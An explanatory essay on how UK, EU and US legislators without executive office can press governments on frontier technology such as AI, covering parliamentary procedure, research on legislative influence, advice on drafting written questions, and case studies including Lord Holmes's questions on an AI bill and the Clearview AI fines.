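# What legislators outside government can do about frontier technology, and what has worked

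## Who these legislators are and what limits them

A non-government legislator is a member of a legislature who holds no executive office. The term covers every UK MP and peer who is not a minister, every member of the European Parliament and every member of the US Congress. They can ask questions, publish, make proposals and vote, but none of them can sign a government contract, issue a regulation or instruct a civil servant.

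Those powers are especially hard to use on frontier technology, meaning technology whose capabilities are advancing faster than the law on it. Today that is mainly advanced artificial intelligence (AI); earlier cases include embryo research, telecoms networks and surveillance systems. Ministers and agencies often settle policy in these fields before any statute exists. How early and how forcefully legislators can intervene depends a good deal on the constitution they work under.

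### The United Kingdom

British ministers sit in Parliament and stay in office only while the House of Commons, the elected chamber of 650 MPs, supports them. A backbencher is an MP or peer who is neither a minister nor an opposition spokesperson. Backbenchers far outnumber ministers, but ministers control most of the Commons' time. In each session, which usually lasts about a year, the chamber's standing orders give government business priority at every sitting except for 20 days for opposition parties, 35 days for debates that backbenchers choose, and 13 Fridays for private member's bills, which are introduced by MPs or peers who are not ministers.

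The government also sets the pace of its own bills through a programme motion, which fixes the time for each stage. On 21 May 2026 the Commons agreed, without a recorded vote, the programme and money motions for a bill to nationalise the steel industry, according to the list of *Decisions in House of Commons* on TheyWorkForYou, a site that tracks Parliament. To pass a bill faster, ministers can propose an allocation of time motion, which shortens the stages further. MPs passed one in June 2026 by 233 votes to 94, and 231 of the 233 were Labour MPs, according to the voting record for the UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026).

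Majorities of that kind depend on the whips, the party managers who tell MPs how to vote and report MPs' complaints to ministers. Ministers, and the unpaid MPs who assist them, must vote with the government or resign. Backbenchers have more freedom, but the whips influence promotion, and a party can "withdraw the whip", which expels an MP from its parliamentary group. Labour did this to seven MPs at the end of the first big debate after its 2024 election victory, and later to Karl Turner, who had spoken out against plans to limit jury trials.

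The Institute for Government's *How big is the Labour government's majority?* includes both cases and puts the count on 24 August 2026 at 403 voting Labour MPs against 236 others, a working majority of 167. The count leaves out the Speaker and deputies, who do not normally vote, and the seven Sinn Féin members, who do not take their seats. More than 80 Labour MPs would therefore have to vote with a united opposition to defeat the government. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and Labour held Starmer's old seat in October, according to Xinhua's *Labour retains former PM's seat in London by-election* (2026).

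A majority of that size makes defeat unlikely, but ministers still respond to their own backbenchers. In July 2025, with Labour's majority about as large as it is now, a backbench revolt forced ministers to gut their welfare reforms during the debate itself (Hansard Society, *Labour's welfare meltdown*, 2025). Rebellions have become more common since the 1950s, according to the political scientist Meg Russell. No government backbencher cast a rebellious vote in two parliamentary sessions of that decade, but there were rebellions in 28 per cent of recorded votes in the parliament of 2005 to 2010, and in 35 per cent under the coalition that followed. Commons defeats stayed rare. According to Russell's *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament*, the larger effect came through concessions, where a government changes its own policy or bill to avoid a defeat or end a dispute, and through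 anticipated reactions, where ministers draft a policy from the outset to avoid expected opposition.

This gives a backbencher in the governing party a vote that the government is counting on, which an opposition MP lacks. Anthony King made the point in a 1976 analysis that Russell, Gover and colleagues revisit in *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*. King argued that when one party holds the Commons and the Lords is weak, the swing voters are that party's own backbenchers, but the Lords is no longer weak.

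The House of Lords is the unelected second chamber. Most members are appointed for life on a prime minister's recommendation, and a group of Church of England bishops sits with them. The chamber also contained hundreds of hereditary peers, most of them Conservatives, until a 1999 Act removed all but 92. That left the two main parties roughly level, with the Liberal Democrats and the crossbenchers (peers independent of any party) between them. The remaining hereditary peers lost their right to sit on 29 April 2026, according to Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026). The House of Lords Library counts 85 who were still there when the bill to remove them completed its final stages, including 44 Conservatives, 31 crossbenchers and four Labour members. Some have since returned as life peers.

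The change helped Labour but did not give it control. The UK Parliament's *Lords membership* page, in a count from before a batch of new peerages in July 2026, listed 767 members: 242 Conservatives, 215 Labour peers, 154 crossbenchers, 74 Liberal Democrats, 45 non-affiliated members, 22 bishops and 15 others. The UK Parliament's *Find Members of the House of Lords* gives a later total of 797. Even if all 30 extra members sat for Labour, the party would have less than a third of the House.

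Any majority in the Lords is therefore an alliance. Between 1999 and 2010 peers defeated the Labour government 458 times, by Russell's count, usually with Liberal Democrats casting the deciding votes. On 16 April 2026 they defeated the present Labour government by 225 to 144, insisting on a change to a policing bill that the Commons had rejected. The voting list for the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) shows 144 Conservatives on the winning side, only enough to tie, so the other 81 votes decided the result. Procedure also helps peers, because the Lords has no programme motions and a member who tables an amendment can normally get it debated. Peers with life appointments and no voters to face have less reason to fear a whip, too.

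### What the Lords can delay, and what it lets through

The Lords can delay most bills but not block them, because the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 allow a bill to become law without the Lords' agreement. While the Houses disagree, a bill goes back and forth between them, an exchange known as ping-pong. The Commons can reject amendments that cost money by claiming financial privilege, its right to the final word on spending and taxation.

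The Lords can delay a money bill, one that the Speaker certifies as dealing only with taxation, public spending or government borrowing, for at most a month. To override the Lords on other bills, the Commons must first pass the bill and send it to the Lords at least a month before the session ends. If peers reject it, or insist on amendments that MPs will not accept, MPs must pass the same bill again in the next session, at least a year after its second reading (the debate on its principle) in the first session. If the Lords refuses again, the bill goes to the monarch for assent without the Lords' agreement. The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) puts the shortest possible delay at about 13 months. The procedure does not apply to bills that start in the Lords or that would extend the life of a parliament beyond five years.

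Governments have completed this longer procedure only seven times since 1911. Three other times, ministers brought a bill back in a second session and the Lords gave way. Peers also often back down in the first session because they know the procedure exists, though the Hansard Society says nobody can accurately estimate how often.

Overriding the Lords delays a bill and also limits how far ministers can update it. Under the *Parliament Act 1911*, as amended, the second bill must be identical to the first except for changes that the passage of time makes necessary or that reflect the Lords' earlier amendments. MPs can suggest other changes, but these enter the bill only if peers agree. A government that forced through a technology bill this way would be enacting a text more than a year old. The Lords' power of delay therefore matters most when a minister needs a law soon or expects to keep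 revising it.

The Salisbury convention, by contrast, is a restraint that peers accept as a political understanding, though it has no legal force. In 1945 a Labour government with a very large Commons majority faced an overwhelmingly Conservative House of Lords. The Conservative leader there, the future Marquess of Salisbury, accepted that peers should not block measures the winning party had put to voters in its manifesto. In 2006 a joint committee of both Houses described the modern version, under which the Lords gives a manifesto bill a second reading, does not pass "wrecking" amendments that defeat the manifesto's intention, and returns the bill in time for the Commons to consider any changes.

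Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, so the Salisbury convention would protect a bill carrying out that promise from outright rejection by the Lords. Peers could still try to change what the rules required, because the convention allows ordinary amendments to manifesto bills. It would not restrain them on a subject the manifesto did not mention.

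### The European Union

In the EU, three institutions share the lawmaking that a British government does with its Commons majority. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. Each proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which has 720 members elected in 27 countries, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. Both amend the proposal, and both must adopt the same text. They usually agree on it in closed negotiations called trilogues.

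A member of the European Parliament (MEP) cannot introduce a bill as a British or American legislator can. Parliament as a whole may ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. Once a proposal exists, MEPs have more freedom to shape it than most British backbenchers have with a bill. No government falls when a proposal fails, and none of Parliament's cross-national political groups has a majority, so the groups have to build one for each law. Much of that work falls to the rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position on a proposal and leads its negotiators. An MEP from a mid-sized party can be rapporteur for a major technology law.

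The Council's members represent national governments, so it has no backbenchers. It decides on most technology laws by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, together containing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An MEP who wants to change the Council's position has to persuade enough national governments, either directly or through members of those countries' parliaments.

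### The United States

The US Constitution forbids anyone who holds federal executive office to sit in Congress. All 435 House members and 100 senators are therefore outside the government, including those in the president's party, and "backbencher" has no exact American equivalent. Members cannot bring down a president with a vote of no confidence, and a president cannot call an early election to discipline them. Parties have whips in Congress, but a member who defies them does not risk bringing down the government or losing a ministerial career. Members often face a more immediate danger from a challenger in the next party primary.

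Members differ in how much control they have over procedure. The majority party in each chamber supplies the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing and a vote and which witnesses to call. Many committees' rules also let the chair decide when to issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. The senior minority member on the same committee can question the witnesses and write to the agency, but normally cannot call the hearing or compel an answer. In the House, the majority's leaders also decide which bills reach the floor and, through the Rules Committee, usually which amendments members may offer. A bill's supporters can bypass the leaders with a petition, but it needs 218 signatures, a majority of the whole House.

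The Senate gives individual members more leverage than the House does. It handles much of its routine business by unanimous consent, so a single senator of either party can slow that business by placing a hold, which is a notice that the senator will object. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so the majority normally needs some votes from the minority. In both chambers, delaying a bill is easier than passing one, since the president can veto a bill and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

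### Four kinds of power over an executive

Despite these differences, a legislator in any of the three systems can do four things to an executive: make it disclose information, make it answer in public, change its legal powers, and withhold the money or consent it needs. The first two leave the decision with the executive but change what others know about the decision and how hard it is to defend politically. The last two can bind the executive, and they nearly always require a majority, or a rule that the majority must get the objector's agreement.

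| Effect on the executive | United Kingdom | European Parliament | US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Written questions; letters to ministers; motions for papers | Written questions; requests for documents | Letters to agencies; subpoenas; reporting duties in law |
| Answer in public | Oral questions; debates; committee hearings; cross-party campaigns | Oral questions; debates; committee hearings and inquiries | Committee hearings; floor speeches; joint letters |
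| Change legal powers | Private member's bills; amendments to government bills | Amendments to Commission proposals; requests for a proposal | Bills; amendments to defence and other must-pass bills |
| Withhold money or consent | Votes against bills or regulations; delay in the Lords | Rejection of laws or of the budget; objections to Commission rules; censure | Riders (conditions on spending bills); holds; votes against nominees |

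The power over spending in the bottom row is much weaker in Britain than in the United States. MPs approve spending in large departmental totals. They can propose cutting a total but not raising it, and a government with a majority does not expect to lose the vote. Congress writes the spending bills itself and can bar an agency from spending money on a named purpose.

### Policy made without a bill

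Governments make much technology policy without a bill, because they already have general powers to buy things, fund research, advise and make agreements. In November 2023 British ministers set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, inside a government department without an Act of Parliament, and it began testing companies' models with their agreement. In the same month NHS England awarded the contract for its national data platform to a group led by the American software company Palantir. In July 2023 the White House announced safety commitments from seven AI companies without a vote in Congress. In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. An EU law called for the code, but MEPs did not vote on its wording.

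Ministers have practical reasons to prefer guidance and voluntary arrangements to legislation. A bill competes with others for time, may take a year or more to pass, and gives opponents a chance to amend it. Ministers can change guidance in a week. Companies may also show a government an unreleased model voluntarily even if they would fight a legal duty to do so.

Legislators can amend only a text that is put before them, and at Westminster an amendment must also fall within the subject of the bill. An MP who dislikes a government's agreement with an AI company therefore cannot move to strike out one of its clauses. The company and the department can revise the agreement without a vote, and commercial confidentiality may keep its important terms secret. Regulations made under an existing Act are a partial exception because they usually come before Parliament, but members can almost never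 amend them, only accept or reject them whole.

Legislators can still address policy of this kind through questions, hearings and committee inquiries, and in Washington through conditions on spending. When a bill on a related subject comes up, they can also try to add a duty to publish contracts or report on agreements. Governments return to the legislature when voluntary arrangements are not enough, because they cannot fine a company for ignoring guidance or bind it to an agreement it refuses to sign. Ministers generally need a statute, and therefore legislators' votes, to compel a developer to hand over a model for testing.

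## How to tell whether a legislator changed policy

A legislator has changed policy if the executive does something it would not have done without that legislator. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and the people involved are poor witnesses. Campaigning members like to claim victories, and ministers like to say they had planned the change all along. Five questions help to separate a real effect from a coincidence:

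1. What was the executive's stated position before the legislator acted?
2. What changed?
3. Did the change come after the legislator's action, and does it match what the legislator asked for?
4. What else could explain the change?
5. Did the executive carry it out?

England's ban on smoking in enclosed public places shows how the test works. Labour's Health Bill of 2005–06 originally exempted some premises. The Commons Health Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published a critical report calling for a complete ban, and its members lobbied for one. Ministers then conceded a free vote, in which party whips don't tell MPs how to vote, and MPs overwhelmingly backed the complete ban, as Russell and colleagues recount. The ban took effect in July 2007.

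The government's earlier position is on record, and the change came after the committee's report and matched it. But Ireland had banned smoking in pubs in 2004, and health charities were campaigning for the same ban in England. The committee probably helped win the free vote, but it is less likely to have caused the ban by itself.

Some victories fail on the last question. Russell lists outlawing caste discrimination among the policy changes peers won by defeating the government. The resulting 2013 Act required ministers to add caste to equality law by order, but in 2018 they announced that they would rely on existing case law instead.

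### Five possible outcomes

| Outcome | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The executive keeps its policy and reveals nothing new | A minister repeats the published position and the member gives up |
| New information | The executive reveals a fact, a reason or an intention | A minister explains how a clause would work, in reply to an amendment tabled to find out |
| Promise or review | The executive undertakes to act or think again, but nothing has changed yet | A minister promises guidance and an MP withdraws an amendment |
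| Change in law or policy | The executive's rules, spending or practice differ from its earlier position | The coalition deleted a list of 150 bodies facing possible abolition from its Public Bodies Bill |
| Change later reversed | The executive or a later vote undoes the change | Gordon Brown's government dropped its plan to privatise Royal Mail after backbench dissent; the coalition privatised it in 2013 |

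A case can later move to another row, so any verdict needs a date. Promises are the hardest outcome to grade. Some produce nothing, but others may give a backbencher all they wanted, such as better guidance, more money or a clear statement of what a clause means. British courts can consider a minister's statement in Hansard, the official record of debates, when they interpret an unclear law.

### Why votes alone understate influence

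The most detailed figures on amendments come from Westminster. Russell and colleagues tracked all 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills between 2005 and 2012. They chose bills that varied in department, length and level of controversy, and conducted more than 120 interviews with ministers, other members, officials and lobbyists.

A simple count of votes makes the government look almost unbeatable. Parliament agreed to 839 of the 886 amendments that ministers proposed, or 95 per cent. Other members proposed 3,475 and won 125, all but four of them in the Lords, and later votes overturned 99 of the 125. Only 26 survived, or about 0.7 per cent. (The article gives the rate as below 0.01 per cent, which is an arithmetical slip.)

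That count leaves out most successful amendments from other members, because they become law under a minister's name. Typically a member proposes a change, a minister promises to consider it, the member withdraws it, and the minister introduces a government version some weeks later. Ministers prefer this route because it gives them time to consult colleagues, lets government lawyers do the drafting and denies the opposition a clear victory.

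The researchers followed ideas through this process by grouping amendments with similar effects into 2,050 "strands" and tracing each one through both Houses. They found that 69 per cent of government amendments were technical or tidying changes with little policy substance. Of the rest, 60 per cent followed pressure from members outside the government. People other than ministers started 294 of the 476 strands that contributed to a change in policy.

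Many of the failed amendments had purposes other than changing the law. Opposition spokespeople told the researchers that they tabled amendments to find out what a clause meant, advertise their own policies, embarrass ministers or move an important debate to a better time of day. Almost 90 per cent of the strands they started had no discernible effect on the bill, but a spokesperson who wanted an explanation and got one still succeeded.

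Proposals with support from more than one party led to change more often. Between 2005 and 2010, 20 per cent of the cross-party strands that began outside government led to change, compared with 7 per cent of those with support from a single party. Under the coalition, the figures were 33 and 20 per cent. These comparisons do not prove that adding a supporter from another party wins a concession, because popular or easily accepted proposals also attract supporters more readily.

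### Influence before any vote

Votes and amendments also don't show anticipated reactions, the changes ministers make in advance. *Legislation at Westminster* (Russell and Gover 2017, Conclusion) describes six "faces" of parliamentary power, and visible amendments are just one of them. The others include anticipated reactions, putting an issue on the political agenda and exposing ministers to scrutiny.

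Since the late 1990s, Whitehall departments have had to write a "handling strategy" before introducing a bill that sets out where Parliament may object and how ministers will respond. Backbench pressure can produce a whole bill. Labour MPs and trade unions spent years pressing for a law on corporate manslaughter, and senior ministers and civil servants eventually introduced one, somewhat reluctantly.

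Russell reached a similar conclusion with the political scientist Philip Cowley. They combined more than 500 interviews with four datasets, covering backbench rebellions, Lords defeats, bill amendments and select committee recommendations. Governments largely carried out 44 per cent of the committee recommendations whose outcome the researchers could measure. Of 406 Lords defeats on legislation between 1999 and 2012, 44 per cent ended in a policy win for the Lords or a draw. Defeats rose at first, then became less frequent up to 2010. Russell argues that this was almost certainly because ministers had learned what peers would accept, not because peers had become timid. If so, a fall in defeats can be a sign of growing influence.

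The argument is plausible but easy to abuse. If both a defeat and the absence of one count as influence, no evidence could show that Parliament is weak. Ministers and their backbenchers also agree about most things, so ministers may write a bill that backbenchers like without fearing them. A claim of anticipated reaction needs direct evidence, such as an earlier draft that differs from the published policy, a handling strategy that lists the likely rebels, or an official's account of the decision.

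### Why counting every concession overstates influence

One concession can appear in a tally many times. When the coalition deleted the list of 150 bodies from the Public Bodies Bill, it settled 70 strands at once, nearly a quarter of all the strands from outside government that led to change across the 12 bills. Russell and colleagues reduced this problem by coding one strand in such a group as successful and the others as neither successful nor unsuccessful, but a campaigner counting victories would have no reason to make the same adjustment.

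Concessions also vary in size. Some of those in the 12 bills merely gave Parliament more control over later regulations, while others reversed a central policy. A minister may put a harsh clause in a bill expecting to give it up, in which case the final law is what the department wanted from the start. The only way to detect this is to compare the final text with the government's position before the bill, as well as with the bill's first draft.

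It can also be hard to tell who deserves credit for a change. According to Russell, pressure groups were often behind both government and non-government amendments. A company, a charity and a peer may all ask for the same change in the same month, and the minister may have listened mainly to the company. On identity cards, Conservatives and Liberal Democrats pushed to remove compulsion from the scheme and got the government to reverse its position. But Labour's manifesto had promised a voluntary scheme, and Labour backbenchers were uneasy about breaking that promise. The opposition's amendments forced the government to address the issue, but they might well have failed if the governing party had been united.

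### Scoring members of Congress

The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman score each member of the US Congress on how far the member's bills get. Their research centre, the Center for Effective Lawmaking, explains the calculation in its *Methodology*. It follows bills through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the member's chamber and enactment. A commemorative bill, such as one renaming a building, counts for 1 point, an ordinary substantive bill for 5 and a bill that drew notable coverage for 10. At each stage, the member receives a share of the chamber's total points. The score is the sum of the five shares, multiplied by N/5, where N is the number of members in the chamber, so the average is always 1.

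Legislative effectiveness scores depend heavily on party control. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) reports that in the House from 2023 to 2025, minority members averaged 0.55, majority members 1.44 and committee chairs 2.47. The gap was much narrower in the Senate, where the minority averaged 0.88 and the majority 1.11. Volden and Wiseman therefore also compare each member with a benchmark for members of similar seniority, party status and committee position.

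Since the 2021–2023 Congress, they have also credited sponsors when much of a bill's text appears in another member's law. They find the borrowed text by comparing five-word sequences. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced 59 bills, and Congress put substantial parts of at least 11 of them into other laws. He ranked second among House Republicans, though he would have looked ineffective under the older method because none of his bills became law under its own name. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat in the minority, got ten bills into law the same way and ranked first in his party.

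The scores do not show whether a member changed the executive's mind, because a bill the president wanted counts as much as one the president opposed. Members also get no points for blocking a bill, holding up a nominee or extracting documents from an agency. A high score is therefore good evidence of skill at passing laws, but much weaker evidence of skill at influencing an executive in other ways.

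### Tracing words in European laws

*The origins of EU legislation* (Laloux and Delreux, 2021) used software to trace the origin of each word in 219 EU laws adopted between 2012 and 2018. Most of the text came from the Commission's proposal, and trilogues added little new text. The Commission's share was smaller where the institutions disagreed more.

*Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?*, an earlier draft of the research, covers 278 laws. On average, about 62 per cent of a law's words were already in the Commission's proposal, 24 per cent appeared in the positions of both Parliament and the Council, 6 per cent came from Parliament alone and 3 per cent from the Council alone. Trilogues supplied about 4 per cent.

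These shares measure wording rather than power. The Commission often drafts with Parliament's likely objections in mind, so some of its 62 per cent may reflect those objections. The Council usually settles its position after Parliament and may adopt some of Parliament's amendments, which would then count as shared text. The Council can also win by refusing a change, which adds no words to the law.

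Parliament's committees filter individual MEPs' proposals before they reach the Council. *War of Words* (Kristof, Grossglauser and Thiran, 2020) covers 449,493 edits that 1,214 MEPs proposed over ten years. Committees accepted 37.7 per cent of them in the 2009–14 term and 25.7 per cent in the next. For the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, they accepted 9 per cent of 3,154 edits. MEPs had proposed many rival changes to the same passages, and a committee can accept only one version of each. On a law about transportable pressure equipment, where no edits clashed, committees accepted 97 per cent. The GDPR figure therefore mostly reflects how contested the law was. It also doesn't show how many accepted edits survived the later negotiations with the Council.

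### Technology cases and missing failures

Few of these studies examine technology policy separately. The 12 Westminster bills included two on identity cards but none mainly about telecoms, online services or AI. Studies of bills also leave out guidance, contracts and voluntary agreements.

The American scores are a partial exception, because they include a separate technology category. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Interest & Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) reports that Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who chaired a committee, had the highest technology score in the House, 34.2, compared with an average of 1. Volden and Wiseman warn that when Congress does little on a subject, a few successful bills can produce a very high score, because the scores in each subject must add up to 448, the number of House members who proposed bills.

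Much of the evidence on technology has to come from case histories, which suffer from selection bias because people tend to write up the campaigns that achieved something. If ten MPs ask questions about police algorithms and only the one who changes policy gets a case study, asking questions will look far more reliable than it is. Case histories can show that a tactic can work, and how, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

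The Westminster study avoids part of this problem by counting every amendment to the bills it examined, including those that failed. Of the 1,864 strands that began outside government, 294, or about one in six, contributed to a change in policy. That figure includes many amendments whose sponsors never expected to change the law, so it probably understates a serious attempt's chance of success.

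## Questions and letters that make the executive disclose

Any member of the three legislatures can question the executive without winning a vote or persuading a party leader. Parliament expects British ministers to reply, and a treaty requires the European Commission to reply, but American agencies can usually ignore a letter from a single member. No individual member in any of the three systems can force a useful answer, so a lot depends on how the member words the question and responds to a poor reply.

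### Written questions at Westminster

A written question asks a department for information or action, and Parliament publishes the minister's reply. The government answered 80,810 written questions from MPs in 2025, at an average cost of £219, according to the Commons Procedure Committee (2026).

An ordinary question should get an answer within five working days. For a named-day question, the MP picks the date for the answer, which can be as early as the third sitting day after submitting it. Each day, an MP can submit up to five named-day questions, and up to 20 questions of both kinds combined through the online system. The Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026) notes that there is no limit on ordinary questions submitted on paper.

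Departments often miss the deadlines. They are supposed to answer 85 per cent of questions on time, but the Cabinet Office, where the AI minister now works, recently managed 66 and 75 per cent on two measures, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers. The Procedure Committee monitors the figures and calls ministers in to explain them. MPs cannot compel an answer, as McCaffrey's *Parliamentary questions* (2026), a comparison of several legislatures, confirms.

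MPs can currently submit as many written questions as they like during a recess of a week or more. Seven MPs submitted over half of the nearly 6,500 that arrived in summer 2026. In November the government backed a cap of 20 questions for a recess of up to a week, plus ten for each extra week, as Self reported in *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions* (2026). The Commons still had to vote on the change at that point.

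Peers have tighter limits of six written questions a day and 12 a week. Answers are due within two weeks, though some come sooner. On 10 June 2026 a peer asked who is responsible when an AI tool used in an NHS clinical decision causes harm. The answer was due on 24 June and came on 17 June (UK Parliament, 2026).

Clerks check every question from an MP before it goes to a department. In 2025 they queried about one in six, most often because the wording was unclear or loaded, the question repeated an earlier one, or the subject was not a minister's responsibility, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Table Office relating to Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026). The last reason matters for technology because MPs cannot ask a minister why an AI company released a model, though they can ask what the company told the government beforehand.

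### Oral and urgent questions

Each department's ministers answer questions in the Commons chamber every few weeks. MPs enter a random draw to ask one, and those drawn can follow the minister's prepared answer with a supplementary question the minister has not seen. Most sessions end with topical questions, in which MPs can ask about any of the department's work without giving notice of the subject.

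An MP's odds of getting to ask an oral question are poor. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative MP, complained in November 2026 that only three of his last 87 oral questions had won a place. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, he told the Procedure Committee that named-day written questions help him prepare for a possible oral one. The written answer gives the MP a fact, or a refusal to answer, to raise with the minister in person.

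An MP can ask the Speaker to allow an urgent question on a matter that cannot wait. If the Speaker agrees, a minister has to come to the chamber the same day. The equivalent in the Lords is the private notice question, which a peer submits to the Lord Speaker by noon, or by 10 a.m. when the House sits early. Ministers can also repeat their answer to a Commons urgent question in the Lords, where peers then have ten minutes to question them. In July 2026 an urgent question about the closure of the science department put Burnham's new government under pressure to explain its AI funding and strategy, according to Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026).

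A peer can table seven ordinary oral questions in a calendar year. The limit for topical questions, which the Lords chooses by ballot, is four. The annual cap was meant to let more members take part, according to *House of Lords* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. Other peers can join in once the first has asked, so one question on AI often involves half a dozen members.

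Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked in October 2026 whether the Lords would try out a regular question slot for AI, given how fast the technology was moving. Lord Ponsonby, the Senior Deputy Speaker, replied on 14 October that the procedure committee had "no plans" to do so. He argued that topical questions, private notice questions and written questions already give peers enough flexibility (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, HL3851). These let peers respond quickly to a particular event, but a peer who wants to ask about AI every month has to rely on written questions, or on colleagues willing to use their own oral questions on the subject.

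### Writing a question that is hard to evade

In November 2025 Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a Labour peer, asked a minister to reassure the Lords that the government was regularly stress-testing threats from the misuse of AI. The minister replied that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and worked closely with security experts. This was a reasonable answer to the question, but the minister did not say what the tests had found or whether any company had changed a model as a result.

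A better question asks for something that the department either has or does not have. Baroness Jones's question could become three:

- **A date:** On what date did the AI Security Institute last finish testing a model before its public release?
- **A number:** How many of the models tested since 1 January 2025 did the institute test before release, and in how many of those cases did it advise the developer to delay release or add safeguards?
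- **A document:** Will the government place in the Library of the House its agreements with AI developers on access to unreleased models and, if not, on what grounds?

These work better as separate questions, because a minister asked all three together can answer the easiest and skip the others. A fixed starting date prevents the department from choosing a flattering period. Asking for the grounds of a refusal is also useful, since "commercially confidential", "not held centrally" and "too expensive to collect" call for different follow-ups.

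Suppose the minister replies to the third question that the institute works closely with developers and cannot comment on commercial arrangements. An MP can then table a question that begins "Pursuant to the Answer of", followed by that answer's date and question number, and ask how many agreements are in force, with which companies, and when each was signed. Confidentiality may justify withholding a contract's terms, but it is a much weaker reason for refusing to say how many contracts exist. The Hansard Society found that between 5 and 8 per cent of written questions from July 2024 to December 2025 were "pursuant" questions of this kind.

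A precise question doesn't always get a precise answer. In June 2025 a peer quoted a minister's promise of a consultation on the most advanced AI models and asked "on what date" it would begin. Lord Vallance, then a science minister, replied two weeks later that it would begin "later this year", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The peer still got a deadline that others could hold the government to.

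An MP who gets a bad answer to a parliamentary question can request the same information under the Freedom of Information Act. That takes longer, but the Information Commissioner can order a department to comply, which nobody can do with a parliamentary question. The Procedure Committee says that departments must never withhold from an MP what they would have to release to the public under the Act. But when an MP raised inconsistencies in the Cabinet Office's approach in April 2026, the Leader of the House replied that individual departments should decide how to respond, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026).

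### Lord Holmes and the missing AI bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who has introduced his own AI bill, repeatedly asked when the government would legislate, and its answers grew weaker.

On 10 February 2025 Lord Vallance told Holmes that the government was "developing legislative proposals" on the most powerful AI systems and intended to introduce them. On 29 April he said that the government "remain committed" to a law and would begin a consultation later that year (Parallel Parliament, 2025). By 21 July the consultation was in preparation and Parliament would hear more "in due course". On 3 September Holmes asked whether it would appear that month. Vallance replied, "I can confirm that it will not be September," and declined to say more, according to Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025).

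On 17 November a new minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told Holmes that she could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill" and promised only to keep Parliament informed about "any consultations", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In January 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, reminded her that Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation and that 18 months had passed without a consultation or a draft bill. Her reply, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), left open whether there would be a consultation.

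Holmes then secured a short debate, held on 4 June, on the case for an AI bill covering all sectors. According to Westminster Brief, one speaker pointed out that the King's Speech, which lists the government's planned bills for the session, had not mentioned an AI bill. On 16 July a minister asked about AI legislation pointed instead to a planned "regulation for growth Bill". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to a Commons committee chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan 2026), he announced plans for a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider how its existing cyber security bill could better protect essential services.

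Holmes's questions produced new information but no change in policy. He did not get his bill, and the government moved further from one while he was asking. The questions did give other members a dated series of commitments to quote, and Clement-Jones's challenge relied on the same kind of record. The omission of a bill from the King's Speech is stronger evidence that it had lost priority than any single evasive answer, because ministers routinely decline to discuss bills planned for future sessions.

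### Questions in the European Parliament

An MEP can put up to 20 written questions to the Commission or the Council in any three months. The usual deadline for an answer is six weeks. Each MEP can mark one question a month as a priority, which shortens the deadline to three weeks. If an answer is late, a parliamentary committee can put the question on its own agenda. The EU treaties oblige the Commission to reply to MEPs, but they set no standard for how informative the reply must be.

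The bigger limitation is that the Commission often does not control what an MEP asks about. National governments run the police, and national regulators enforce most privacy law. If an MEP asks about a police force's software, the Commission may correctly reply that another authority is responsible.

In January 2020 *The New York Times* revealed how widely American police used a searchable database of faces built by Clearview AI, an American company that had copied billions of photographs from websites. MEPs asked the Commission whether European police were using it too and whether that was legal. A group that included the Dutch liberal Sophie in 't Veld also wrote to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators. The board replied in June 2020 that police use of such a service would probably not comply with EU law. That was more useful than a reply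 from the Commission alone, because the board's members could investigate police forces and, in some countries, fine them.

In February 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using Clearview unlawfully. The regulator had opened its investigation after press reports, so the MEPs cannot claim to have started it. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview itself €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintained that EU law did not apply to it. The French regulator fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying with the first decision.

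The European Parliament called for a ban on private facial recognition databases of this kind in a non-binding resolution in October 2021. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build such databases by collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The questions and the letter gave MEPs an early legal opinion to cite. But journalists, campaigners and regulators were pursuing Clearview at the same time, and little evidence suggests that the law would have been different without the letter.

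### Letters and requests in Congress

Congress has no question time. A member who wants information from an agency usually writes a letter, often publishes it, and sets a deadline that has no legal force.

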